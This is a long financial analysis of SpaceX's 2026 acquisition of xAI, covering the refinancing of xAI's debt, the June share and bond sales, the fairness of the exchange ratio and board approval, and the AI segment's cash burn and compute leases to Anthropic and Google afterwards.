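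Almost half of the penalties, $518 million, were for xAI's secured notes. That was 17 percent of the amount owed, much more than the 6.25 percent listed in the debt note, probably because SpaceX also had to compensate investors for lost interest. SpaceX was willing to pay a high price to repay the notes quickly. For X's B-3 loan, repaying early was cheaper than waiting until late October, which would have reduced the penalty by about $140 million but required about $190 million more in interest than the bridge loan.

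Only about $1.1 billion of the $20 billion bridge loan was left for other spending, so the loan did little to pay for new data centers. Even the yearly interest saving would have covered only about twelve days of the AI segment's cash burn in early 2026.

The old debts were mostly due in 2029 and 2030, but the bridge loan was due in September 2027, or March 2028 if SpaceX used both extensions. When SpaceX accepted the earlier deadline, it was already planning to sell shares and expected to have other ways to repay the banks. xAI would have taken a much greater risk by swapping its debts for a similar loan on its own.

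Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley arranged the loan, and all five later earned fees from the share sale. They may therefore have offered a good rate both because they hoped to win that business and because they were confident in SpaceX.

Acquiring xAI also put SpaceX in technical default on its existing credit line from 2 February, because the deal broke a limit on how much debt its subsidiaries could owe. The banks waived the default on 2 March, the day SpaceX took out the bridge loan. The default posed little immediate danger because SpaceX owed nothing on the credit line, but it shows that SpaceX completed the merger before it had the new financing and the necessary waiver.

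### How Starlink's earnings support borrowing

The bridge loan limits SpaceX's net debt to 3.75 times its EBITDA, or 4.25 times for a year after certain large acquisitions. To calculate net debt, the banks subtract 85 percent of SpaceX's unrestricted cash from what it owes. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX owed $29.1 billion and held $15.9 billion in cash, so its net debt was:

29.1 − (0.85 × 15.9) = $15.7 billion

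Its adjusted EBITDA over the previous twelve months was its 2025 total, minus the first quarter of 2025, plus the first quarter of 2026:

6.58 − 1.73 + 1.13 = $5.98 billion

Dividing the two gives a ratio of about 2.6, well within the limit. The contract uses its own definitions of debt, cash and EBITDA, so the official ratio may differ. If the banks also count SpaceX's $7.8 billion of short-term securities as cash, the ratio falls to about 1.5. If they instead add roughly $1 billion of leases to the debt, it rises to about 2.8.

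Starlink makes this much borrowing possible. SpaceX can carry $3.75 of net debt for each dollar of EBITDA, so the limit can be divided among the three segments by EBITDA.

| Twelve months to March 2026, $ billion | Adjusted EBITDA | Effect on the net debt limit |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | 7.6 | +28.6 |
| Space | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| AI | −1.7 | −6.5 |
| SpaceX as a whole | 6.0 | 22.4 |

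Starlink had about $3 billion left after capex in 2025, but under this formula its earnings support more than nine times that amount in net debt. The debt figure is larger partly because lenders provide years' worth of money at once, and partly because EBITDA leaves out the cost of new satellites.

The banks also barred SpaceX from selling Starlink's assets to anyone outside the group, so that SpaceX would keep the business most able to repay them. They did not take the satellites as collateral, but X and two xAI subsidiaries also guaranteed the loan.

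xAI and X could not have borrowed under these terms by themselves. Their combined EBITDA was negative, and no amount of net debt is an acceptable multiple of negative earnings. They could have met the limit only by holding so much cash that they had no net debt at all. xAI's earlier lenders relied on collateral and high interest rates instead, and Valor's money was tied to chips.

Even with Starlink, SpaceX could not have funded xAI for long by borrowing alone. At the end of March it could have added about $6.8 billion of net debt before reaching its banks' limit, but the AI segment had burned $8.3 billion in the previous three months. Unless the banks relaxed the limit or used much looser definitions, SpaceX needed to increase its earnings quickly or sell shares.

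### The June 2026 share sale

SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares at $135 each to raise $75 billion, 50% more than the $50 billion it had hoped for in February. Demand was high enough that the banks used their right to buy another 83.3 million shares, which brought the total to $86.25 billion before fees and about $85.7 billion after fees. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) calls the $85.7 billion "gross", but it matches the prospectus's estimate of SpaceX's proceeds after costs.

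SpaceX's new shareholders received only about 4.9 percent of the company. xAI had raised $20 billion at a reported valuation of $230 billion, which would mean giving up about 9 percent. SpaceX raised over four times as much for about half the percentage. Most of SpaceX's value may have come from rockets, Starlink and investors' faith in Musk, so not all of that difference is a benefit of the merger for xAI.

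SpaceX planned to spend the money on AI data centers, launch facilities and rockets, and satellites, but did not commit a set amount to each. Finance chief Bret Johnsen again named Starship, Starlink and AI as uses for SpaceX's funds, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). If SpaceX had spent all $85.7 billion on AI, it would have covered the AI segment's cash burn for about 31 months at the early 2026 rate.

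The bridge loan required SpaceX to use the proceeds of its listing to repay it within six months, but the banks would accept an equal amount from a bond sale instead. SpaceX could therefore repay the loan with new debt and keep the listing proceeds for its own projects. It seems to have planned this, because a table in the prospectus showing its finances after the listing still includes the full $20 billion loan.

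By 19 June SpaceX held $100.8 billion in cash, according to Stocktwits' *SPCX's Inaugural Bond Offering Attracts Over 3x More Demand* (2026). That was enough to repay the bridge loan five times, but SpaceX chose to borrow more.

Selling shares also gave SpaceX more room to borrow. Under the bridge loan's formula, $85.7 billion of cash reduces net debt by about $73 billion. SpaceX's ordinary credit line, which it enlarged to $5 billion in May, has a similar limit, so the cash still helps now that SpaceX has arranged to replace the bridge loan. But this borrowing room shrinks as SpaceX spends the money, unless its new data centers and satellites increase its EBITDA.

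### The bond sale that followed

SpaceX set the terms of its first bond sale on 23 June, eleven days after its shares began trading. Banks had planned to raise $20 billion but increased the amount to $25 billion because of strong demand, according to Quartz (2026). In its announcement, SpaceX (2026) said it would use the money to repay the bridge loan in full, cover fees, and keep the rest for general purposes. The rest was almost $5 billion. SpaceX's *臨時報告書* (2026), a disclosure filed in Japan, confirms that it issued the full $25 billion of bonds on 26 June.

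The bonds fall due between 2031 and 2056 and pay from 5.35 to 6.65 percent, depending on their length. The average is about 5.9 percent, more than the bridge loan cost but less than half of what xAI had paid on its notes a year earlier. The longest bonds give SpaceX 30 years to repay, compared with five years for xAI's notes.

Fitch rated SpaceX BBB+, Moody's rated it Baa1 and S&P rated it BBB, all two to three steps above junk, according to The DESK's *SpaceX seeks bridge loan relief with mega bond issuance*. These ratings made its bonds suitable for many pension funds and insurers that avoid junk debt, so SpaceX could borrow from a much larger group of investors than xAI could in June 2025.

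Those investors still wanted extra interest. The bonds due in 2036 paid 1.4 percentage points more than US government debt, about 0.4 points more than similarly rated companies paid on average, according to Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX's $25 Billion Bond Sale Meets Skepticism from Debt Investors* (2026). Orders peaked at almost $90 billion but fell to $73 billion by the time SpaceX set the price. An extra 0.4 points on all $25 billion of bonds would cost SpaceX about $100 million a year.

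xAI's spending may be part of the reason. Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management said SpaceX's ability to repay its debts depends largely on Starlink's growth and on whether the AI business can support itself before the available equity runs out, according to Outlook Business. But this was also SpaceX's first bond sale and an unusually large one, so investors might have asked for extra interest even without xAI.

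### Whether cheaper capital was the motive

The loans and share sale are the strongest evidence so far that Musk had a financial motive. xAI's burn rate shows only that it needed money, while the loan terms show that joining SpaceX gave it lower interest, longer loans and the ability to borrow against Starlink's earnings. Musk could have foreseen all of this in February 2026, because SpaceX already had cheap credit and was preparing to list its shares, while xAI had struggled to sell debt at much higher rates.

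SpaceX's stated funding strategy also fits this explanation. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it plans to fund its growth through the debt and equity markets open to a public company. But it wrote this after the merger, and any company in its position would need a similar plan.

xAI's financing would have improved even if Musk had merged the companies purely to build data centers in orbit. A weak borrower usually gets better terms when it joins a stronger one, and SpaceX would still have had good reason to replace xAI's expensive debt, so the speed of the refinancing is weak evidence of motive. The technical default even suggests that Musk completed the deal before settling the financing, although he may have been confident that the banks would cooperate.

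SpaceX could also have lowered xAI's borrowing costs without a merger, by guaranteeing its loans or lending it money directly. But SpaceX's other shareholders would then have taken on much of xAI's risk without owning the whole business. Buying more xAI shares would have given them a larger stake, but SpaceX would have had to find the cash. A merger paid for mainly in SpaceX shares avoided both problems.

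Access to tens of billions of dollars from the share sale explains a deal of this size much better than the interest saving alone, because xAI was likely to need another large funding round within the year and could not be sure of getting it. The loan documents show only that Musk had good reason to count on that money. Emails, board papers or presentations to banks from before the merger could show whether he did.

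## What the merger terms gave each group of shareholders

xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company, and SpaceX's owners kept the other four fifths. That division was fair if xAI was worth a quarter as much as SpaceX. Neither company had a public share price to check this against, and Musk controlled both. Judged by recent private share prices, SpaceX's shareholders got fairly good terms, but xAI's price may itself have been too high.

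### What each side exchanged

Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. The agreement valued a SpaceX share at $526.59, which made an xAI share worth $75.46. xAI had about 3.3 billion shares, worth $252 billion in total, including staff options and awards and shares that investors had agreed to buy but not yet paid for. SpaceX had about 1.9 billion shares on the same basis, worth $1,010 billion. The SpaceX count excludes 200 million shares granted to Musk in January 2026, which he earns only if the company reaches certain market values and a million people live on Mars.

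On 4 May 2026 SpaceX split each of its shares into five, so the merger price of $526.59 per share is equivalent to $105.32 per new share. Each xAI share had become about 0.72 of a new share, which was worth $96.73 at the June listing price of $135, or 28 percent more than in the merger.

SpaceX issued 2.2 billion split-adjusted shares for xAI. These made up 19.7 percent of SpaceX's shares at the start of May, excluding shares Musk had not yet earned.

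xAI received no cash, and some even left the combined company, because current and former xAI staff could choose $75.46 a share in cash instead of SpaceX shares. SpaceX spent $2.4 billion buying them out, enough to fund the AI segment for almost four weeks at its early 2026 burn rate. In the same quarter, it spent another $1.9 billion on shares from other holders in unrelated purchases. xAI's outside investors had no cash option in the merger, though those who had not consented could demand a cash payment at fair value under Nevada law.

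Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI became 19 million post-split SpaceX shares, worth $2.6 billion at the listing price. SpaceX canceled the xAI shares it already owned, worth about $4.1 billion at the merger price, but lost nothing because it now owned all of xAI.

xAI's lenders gained too. Its 12.5 percent bonds traded at 107 cents on the dollar before the merger and at 113.5 cents two days after the announcement, according to The Star's *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). On $3 billion of bonds, that is a gain of $195 million. Bond investors evidently thought xAI was more likely to repay them, or to repay them early at a premium, as part of SpaceX.

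They thought so even though SpaceX had no legal duty to pay xAI's debts. SpaceX kept xAI as a separate subsidiary, which limits the parent's liability, according to NDTV's *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*. SpaceX still refinanced the debts within a month. Despite the separation, the city of Baltimore named SpaceX as a defendant in a March 2026 lawsuit over sexualized images made with Grok.

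### How a share swap can transfer wealth

If the exchange ratio is wrong, one group of shareholders gains at the other's expense. Suppose SpaceX was worth $1,000 billion, xAI was worth $100 billion, and the merger created no value. The combined company is worth $1,100 billion. SpaceX's original shareholders own 80 percent of it, or $880 billion, so they have lost $120 billion. xAI's shareholders own the other $220 billion and have gained $120 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

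| True value of SpaceX, $ billion | True value of xAI, $ billion | SpaceX holders' 80 percent | SpaceX holders' gain or loss | xAI holders' gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 880 | −120 | +120 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,040 | +40 | −40 |
| 800 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 250 | 840 | +40 | −40 |

Only the ratio between the two values matters. If both boards overvalued their companies by a quarter, as in the fourth row, neither group gained at the other's expense. The rise in SpaceX's share price by June does not show that the terms were fair, because the price might have risen further without xAI.

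If xAI was worth only $100 billion, the merger would have to add $150 billion to the value of the combined company for SpaceX's shareholders to break even. The saving on xAI's and X's debts, about $1.1 billion a year, is far too small to do that. Most of the gain would have to come from orbital data centers or from AI products that xAI could not have paid for alone.

The effect on Musk's wealth depends on how much of each company he owned. If he owned the same percentage of both, a transfer of value from one to the other would not change it. If his share of xAI was 10 percentage points larger than his share of SpaceX, a $120 billion transfer to xAI's shareholders would have made him $12 billion richer. He held most of the votes in each company, but that does not show how much he owned, because some shares carry ten votes. By May 2026 he owned about 42 percent of the combined company's shares,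 excluding those he had not yet earned, and held about 85 percent of the votes.

### Whether xAI was worth a quarter of SpaceX

The best evidence for the $250 billion valuation is that investors in xAI's January round had paid $75.46 a share, the same price used in the merger. That round valued xAI at a reported $230 billion, so the higher merger figure probably comes from a broader count of shares.

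SpaceX had aimed for $421 a share in a private sale in December, according to The Decoder's *Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*, and the merger price was 25 percent higher. KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* reported that the December sale valued SpaceX at $800 billion. If the companies had merged at their most recent prices before the deal, xAI's shareholders would have received 0.179 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, and almost 24 percent of the combined company. The actual terms gave them a fifth fewer SpaceX shares.

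This comparison favors SpaceX's shareholders only if $75.46 was a realistic price for xAI. Investors signed the agreement to buy at that price on 19 December 2025. By then, people close to Musk were already working toward a merger, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account republished by To Vima (2026), so some investors may have paid more for xAI because they expected to end up with SpaceX shares. The investors were also buying preferred shares, which usually have a claim on a failed company's assets before ordinary shares do, yet the merger gave ordinary xAI shares the same price.

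SpaceX's valuation was also hard to check. In October 2025, SpaceX granted its president options at a pre-split price of $212 a share. The merger, a little over three months later, valued the shares at about two and a half times that. If SpaceX's board set the merger valuation too high, xAI's shareholders received too little.

The merger valued xAI at $250 billion, about 78 times the $3.2 billion in revenue that xAI and X together had in 2025. It valued SpaceX at $1 trillion, about 65 times the revenue of its rocket and Starlink businesses. The two multiples are fairly close, but Starlink's revenue grew by half that year, while revenue at xAI and X grew by 22 percent. The rocket and Starlink businesses also had positive adjusted EBITDA, unlike the AI segment.

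The AI business looks much more expensive when X is excluded. Value the Markets' *Tesla's Conversion of xAI Investment into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* puts X's value at $33 billion when it merged with xAI. If X was still worth that much, the AI business accounted for $217 billion of the price, about 500 times its annualized revenue from the third quarter of 2025. That price makes sense only if buyers expect revenue to grow enormously.

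Some SpaceX investors told the *Journal* they would have liked xAI's holders to get a smaller stake. Steve Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, said nobody could know how accurate the valuations were, since neither company was public. It is unclear whether SpaceX overpaid, because recent prices suggest it did not, while xAI's revenue and losses suggest it may have.

### Who approved the terms

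On 21 January SpaceX created the legal entities it needed for the merger, and within days Morgan Stanley estimated the value of both companies. SpaceX's board valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI's board valued xAI at $250 billion, as of 30 January. The companies signed the agreement on 31 January and announced it on 2 February.

Morgan Stanley advised both sides, according to the *Journal*. The bank's highest estimates were $1.26 trillion for SpaceX and $294 billion for xAI, which would have given xAI's holders about 19 percent of the combined company, close to the 20 percent they received. But it did not provide a fairness opinion, a bank's formal statement that the price is reasonable. Private companies often merge without one, though the two sides usually have different owners who bargain over the price.

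Musk must have been the sole director who approved the merger for xAI, because SpaceX says he sat on xAI's board until the acquisition. The agreement required approval by the boards and shareholders of both companies, but not a separate vote by shareholders without ties to Musk. At SpaceX, shareholder approval required a simple majority of the voting power, which Musk held on his own. At xAI, the preferred shareholders also had to approve the merger as a group.

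Several SpaceX directors had other ties to Musk. Reuters' *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* lists connections to Tesla, PayPal and firms that had financed several of his companies. Antonio Gracias had the clearest conflict. His firm Valor owned SpaceX shares and leased chips to xAI, and the *Journal* reported that Valor's leaders had become more involved in running xAI. Under three leases, one signed after the merger, xAI's subsidiary owes Valor a total of $20.2 billion. Gracias therefore had reason to want a financially stronger owner for xAI, whatever the merger price.

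SpaceX's lawyers considered the conflicts of interest. Robert Little, who helped lead the SpaceX team at Gibson Dunn (2026), said they had to "tackle related party transaction issues", meaning deals between a company and its insiders. xAI had separate lawyers, but they had also advised on its purchase of X, and one had been a lead lawyer on Musk's purchase of Twitter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk’s SpaceX, xAI Merger*. SpaceX did not plan to set up an audit committee to review deals with insiders until it listed its shares.

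The boards' approval is poor evidence that the price was fair, because nobody independent had both the task of opposing the deal and the power to stop it. This weakness in the approval process does not prove that the price was unfair.

The *Journal*'s account also contains unusually direct evidence about motive. It reported that soon after November 2025, merging the companies had become a priority, "given xAI's capital needs and SpaceX's coming IPO". The *Journal* attributed this to people familiar with the deal, who were better placed to know than commentators working from a leaked burn rate. But those people were anonymous, and it is not entirely clear from the wording whether they or the reporters supplied the reason.

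### What finance research predicts

In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997), Jeremy Stein modeled a head office that cannot raise enough money for all its projects. Unlike a bank, it can take money from one division and give it to another with better prospects. Stein called this "winner-picking" and showed that it can create value even if the company cannot raise more money than its divisions could separately.

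If this model fits SpaceX, xAI should receive money only as long as its projects look better than Starlink's or Starship's. SpaceX's decision to rent chips to Anthropic fits the model quite well, because it put expensive equipment to use for a paying rival instead of saving it all for Grok. But the model also suggests that a head office chooses better among a few similar projects, which are easy to compare, and the return on a rocket is hard to compare with the return on a chatbot.

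David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described a less favorable outcome in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000). In their model, managers of weak divisions spend more time lobbying the chief executive because they have less productive work to give up. Because the money belongs mostly to outside shareholders, the chief executive keeps these managers happy with larger investment budgets instead of higher pay, and strong divisions end up subsidizing weak ones.

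Here, that would mean too much money for xAI and too little for Starlink and rockets. There was no sign of a shortage in early 2026, when capex was rising at both businesses because lenders and new shareholders were providing most of the extra money. A shortage would be more likely if that funding ran out. The lobbying explanation doesn't fit well either, because Musk ran xAI himself and, as the largest shareholder, would bear much of the cost of any waste.

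*Propping and Tunneling* (2003), by Eric Friedman, Simon Johnson and Todd Mitton, is closer to this case because it is about people who control several companies. Such owners sometimes take money out of a company at the expense of its other shareholders, which is called tunneling. At other times they put their own money into a struggling company to keep it from failing, because they expect to profit from it later. The paper calls this propping. Debt makes propping more likely, because a company that cannot pay its lenders may fail and leave the owner with nothing.

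This theory predicts that Musk would support xAI while it was behind its rivals but could still catch up, and would stop if its prospects worsened enough. xAI's position in early 2026 fits the first case, and it had expensive debts. But the model assumes that the owner pays for the rescue, whereas Musk shared the cost with SpaceX's other shareholders, who also gave up part of their company. If SpaceX paid too much, the merger was propping for xAI's holders but closer to tunneling for SpaceX's other shareholders.

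### Tesla's purchase of SolarCity

Musk had faced similar accusations over Tesla's $2.6 billion purchase of the solar company SolarCity in 2016. Axios cited that deal as an earlier merger that saved a money-losing business in the name of a distant vision. Tesla shareholders sued Musk for $13 billion, alleging that he had pushed the board into bailing out his own investment, according to Claims Journal's *Court Upholds Musk’s Win in $13B Lawsuit over Tesla-SolarCity Deal* (2023).

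Courts in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, usually defer to a board's judgment. They can apply a stricter test, called entire fairness, if a controlling shareholder or directors with conflicts of interest may have influenced a deal. The defendants must then show that both the process and the price were fair, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Court Says Tesla's SolarCity Acquisition Was Fair*.

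Musk won at trial in April 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in June 2023. The court found that the two sides had negotiated at arm's length with independent advisers, and that "an indisputably independent director" had led the talks, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s $2.6 Billion SolarCity Buyout Ruled Fair* (2023). Tesla had not set up a special committee of independent directors, but Weinstein, Richter and Epstein point out in *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee* that a company can pass the entire fairness test without one.

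The Supreme Court found mistakes in the trial judge's reasoning about the price. He had relied on SolarCity's share price from a day when the market did not know about cash and credit problems that Tesla later discovered, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Tesla’s Acquisition of SolarCity as “Entirely Fair”*. The justices decided that other evidence still supported a fair price.

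SolarCity therefore had financial problems, and Tesla still paid a fair price for it. A merger can rescue a company without cheating the buyer's shareholders, so the ruling does not show whether Musk wanted to save SolarCity. It is even weaker evidence about xAI, because SolarCity had a public share price and an independent Tesla director led the talks. Musk also owned about 22 percent of both companies, according to McGuireWoods' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Tesla’s 2016 Acquisition of SolarCity* (2023), so he stood to gain little from overpaying.

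### xAI's purchase of X

The *Journal* called xAI's purchase of X in March 2025 "a blueprint of sorts" for the SpaceX merger. Musk controlled both xAI and X, neither was public, and xAI paid X's owners in stock, giving them 2.776 xAI shares for each X share. After the SpaceX merger and the share split, each original X share had become almost exactly two SpaceX shares.

The $33 billion price plus X's $12 billion of debt valued the whole business at $45 billion, slightly more than the $44 billion Musk had paid for Twitter in 2022. X had lost advertisers since then, so the price was generous unless its data and audience were worth much more to an AI company. X also owned 250 million xAI shares, which helped support its value. The deal moved Twitter's investors into a company that could raise money much more easily, and the banks that had financed the Twitter purchase eventually recovered about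 the full amount they had lent.

### What the pattern can prove

In all three deals, Musk moved the investors of a company with financial problems into one with better access to capital. This makes a rescue of xAI more plausible, because he had been willing and able to arrange such deals before. It also gave investors good reason to expect his help, which may have made it easier for xAI to raise money.

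Three deals are too few to establish a rule, especially since commentators picked the earlier two because they resembled this one. Musk also gave a business reason each time, and the companies worked together afterward. He has kept other companies separate, including Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and The Boring Company, which builds tunnels. The pattern cannot show whether he would have merged SpaceX and xAI if xAI had been profitable.

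The SolarCity lawsuit led to a trial with sworn testimony about how Tesla had made its decision. A similar case could reveal much more about the xAI merger, but it would be harder to bring. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and The D&O Diary describes recent Texas laws as friendly to companies. However, it notes that merger lawsuits usually become more likely once a company has public investors, as SpaceX has had since June 2026.

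## Results since the merger: what happened to the cash burn

The AI segment has burned cash faster since the merger. Measured as before, by adjusted EBITDA minus capex, it burned $2.8 billion a month in the first quarter of 2026, $4.9 billion a month in the second and probably about $4 billion a month in the third. Over the same period, quarterly revenue grew from $0.8 billion to $7.6 billion, largely because SpaceX began renting xAI's chips to its rival Anthropic. The segment now earns more than it costs to run, so it burns cash only because it keeps buying equipment.

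### The second quarter: more revenue and twice the capex

On 4 August SpaceX (2026) published its first results as a public company. In the three months to June, the AI segment's revenue tripled from the previous quarter to $2,561 million, and its operating loss halved to $1,257 million. Its adjusted EBITDA rose from minus $609 million to $1,146 million. In its prospectus, published during that quarter, SpaceX had predicted that sustained positive adjusted EBITDA was several years away.

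Revenue grew by $1,743 million and adjusted EBITDA by $1,755 million, so almost every extra dollar of revenue was available to pay for equipment. The segment's running costs, excluding depreciation and share-based pay, stayed at about $1.4 billion. SpaceX already had the chips, buildings and power plants, so serving a paying customer added little to those costs.

But capex doubled to $15,828 million. The estimated burn was therefore $14,682 million, or $4.9 billion a month. Assigning all of SpaceX's interest expense to the AI segment would raise the monthly figure to $5.1 billion.

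SpaceX's cash flow statement for the first half of 2026 supports the estimate. The whole company generated $3.5 billion from operations and spent $28.5 billion on capex, a burn of $25.0 billion. Adjusted EBITDA minus capex gives a burn of $23.8 billion, of which the AI segment accounts for $23.0 billion. Some of the cash spent paid for earlier purchases, since SpaceX reduced its unpaid bills by $3.5 billion over the six months.

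In the second quarter, Starlink's segment had $1.2 billion left after capital spending, but the Space segment was $1.4 billion short. Rockets and Starlink together had no surplus to fund AI, as in 2025, and the money for AI came from lenders and shareholders.

The results also give quarterly figures for 2025. From April to June, when Bloomberg first reported a burn of $1 billion a month, the segment's estimated burn was only $0.34 billion a month. In the second half of the year, it averaged $1.7 billion a month. So when Musk agreed to the merger, xAI had been spending well above the rate Bloomberg reported for about six months. At $1.7 billion a month, $20 billion would have lasted just under a year.

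Some of xAI's borrowing also stayed expensive. SpaceX's debt to related parties, which consisted of chip leases with Valor at the end of 2025, grew from $4.5 billion to $13.3 billion in six months. Interest on this debt was $327 million in the second quarter, more than half of SpaceX's total interest expense. That is an annual rate of about 10 percent on the balance at the end of June, far above the rates on SpaceX's bonds.

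### Renting chips to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX calls its compute leases cloud services agreements. The Primer Desk (2026), an anonymous research report based largely on SpaceX's filings, lists the terms of the two largest. Each total in the table is the monthly payment multiplied by the length of the contract.

| Customer | Signed | Payment a month | Ends | Total if it runs to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
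| Anthropic | 3 May 2026 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | About $45 billion |
| Google | 5 June 2026 | $0.92 billion, from October 2026 | June 2029 | About $30 billion |

Either side can end these contracts on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX cannot count on the full $75 billion. It reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from the agreements it signed in the second quarter. This figure covers only the period in which neither side can cancel, and it includes $1.6 billion earned by the end of June. Three months of payments from both customers would come to only $6.5 billion, so the agreements probably start with a longer guaranteed period, or other customers make up the difference.

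The cancellation right helps SpaceX too. If Grok improves and needs more computing power, SpaceX can take the chips back in three months. But if Anthropic leaves, SpaceX keeps the chips, the power plants and the debts, and has to find another customer quickly.

Anthropic's payments seem to have started gradually. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, and took the customer to be Anthropic. That share comes to $1.52 billion, whereas Anthropic would have owed about $2.4 billion at the full rate for the eight weeks between signing and the end of June.

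The accounts also suggest that xAI gave up some of its own computing power to customers. The segment's research costs fell by $201 million from the first quarter to the second, while its cost of revenue, the cost of serving customers, rose by $650 million. A chip's depreciation normally counts as a research cost when the chip trains Grok and as cost of revenue when SpaceX rents it out. Other costs changed too, so the figures don't show how many chips switched from training to rental. But research spending had been climbing quickly for more than a year, and SpaceX added 0.4 gigawatts of chips in the second quarter, so the fall is hard to explain unless customers were using many of the chips.

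On a podcast in June, The Information said xAI had gone from trying to catch up with Anthropic to supplying it with computing power. Martin Peers, the publication's co-executive editor, also discussed how xAI staff had used personal accounts to access Anthropic's models. If xAI's own engineers preferred those models, it made sense for xAI to earn money from its chips by renting them to Anthropic.

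### Income from Grok, X and Cursor

SpaceX divides the segment's revenue into advertising from X and "AI solutions and infrastructure", which combines chip rental with Grok, X subscriptions and other services. For the second quarter, it also disclosed how much revenue the new cloud agreements added, so the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

| $ million | April to June 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
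|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 426 | 343 | 367 |
| New cloud agreements | – | – | About 1,600 |
| Grok, subscriptions and other services | 311 | 475 | About 594 |

Grok, subscriptions and other services brought in $594 million, 25 percent more than in the previous quarter and almost twice as much as a year earlier. Grok's own revenue must have been lower, because the $594 million includes payments for X subscriptions. Chip rental brought in nearly three times that total in its first two months.

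In the second quarter, SpaceX also agreed to buy another AI business, Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SpaceX said Cursor would help it sell AI to businesses, a market where Anthropic was strong and Grok was not. The two companies were already working together, and SpaceX says it trained Grok 4.5, released in July, alongside Cursor.

The $60 billion price of Cursor was almost a quarter of what SpaceX had paid for xAI and X together. SpaceX probably paid mostly in shares, so the purchase diluted its shareholders but added little to its cash burn. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. Paying $60 billion in cash would have left $40 billion before any other spending, but its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to September, shows $51.3 billion in cash alone. The number of SpaceX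 shares also rose by about 405 million between the end of June and mid-October. If all the new shares went to Cursor's owners, the price works out at about $148 a share.

### The third quarter: $7.6 billion of revenue and $16.4 billion of capex

From July to September, the AI segment, by then called Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7,560 million, up from $813 million a year earlier. Advertising accounted for $538 million and solutions and infrastructure for $7,022 million, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The segment brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue (Rogers, *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*, 2026) and more than Starlink's segment, which had $5,248 million.

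If Anthropic paid the full monthly rate throughout, it accounted for $3.75 billion. Google's payments began only in October, so that leaves about $3.3 billion for Cursor, Grok, subscriptions and any other cloud customers. If Grok and X subscriptions grew by another 25 percent, they brought in around $0.7 billion, and Cursor and other cloud customers brought in the remaining $2.5 billion. SpaceX attributed the segment's growth mainly to new cloud agreements, Cursor and wider use of Grok.

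*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports an operating profit of $2.79 billion for SpaceX as a whole. Starlink's segment earned $2.37 billion of it, which leaves $0.42 billion for Space and AI combined. The Space segment lost $0.54 billion in the second quarter, and its revenue then rose by $0.8 billion. If its costs rose by the same amount, it lost $0.54 billion again and the AI segment earned about $0.97 billion. If its costs didn't rise, it made $0.26 billion and the AI segment earned only $0.16 billion.

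The AI segment's depreciation and share-based pay came to $2.4 billion in the second quarter. If neither changed, adjusted EBITDA was at least $2.6 billion. It was at most about $6.1 billion, unless the segment cut its other running costs below their second-quarter level while absorbing Cursor.

| AI segment, $ million | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026, estimated |
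|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 818 | 2,561 | 7,560 (reported) |
| Operating result | −2,469 | −1,257 | +160 to +970 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −609 | +1,146 | +2,600 to +6,100 |
| Capex | 7,723 | 15,828 | 16,444 (reported) |
| Burn | 8,332 | 14,682 | 10,300 to 13,900 |
| Burn per month | 2,777 | 4,894 | 3,400 to 4,600 |

The true burn was probably in the upper half of that range. Adjusted EBITDA could have reached $6.1 billion only if depreciation and share-based pay had more than doubled in three months. SpaceX was adding chips quickly and had just acquired Cursor's staff, so both expenses must have risen, but probably not by that much.

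The segment's capex exceeded its revenue by $8.9 billion, or $3.0 billion a month. Its cash burn was therefore at least about three times the rate reported in headlines about the merger, even before counting operating costs.

EconoTimes' *SpaceX Posts $4.4 Billion Profit as Capital Spending Exceeds Revenue* (2026) reported that SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capex across all three segments, against revenue of $14.6 billion. SpaceX could still report a net profit of $4.4 billion because most of the capex will only reduce profit in later years. Net profit was also $1.6 billion higher than operating profit, so a large part of it came from sources other than running the business.

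### Customer prepayments and the bank balance

Customers who pay in advance could make the real burn lower than these estimates. If a customer pays $12 billion at the start of a year for twelve months of computing, SpaceX receives all the money in the first month but records only $1 billion of revenue, because it has provided only a month of service. Its burn that month is $11 billion lower than an estimate based on revenue, and in each of the next eleven months it is $1 billion higher. Prepayments therefore help SpaceX pay for chips sooner but don't reduce its burn over the whole contract.

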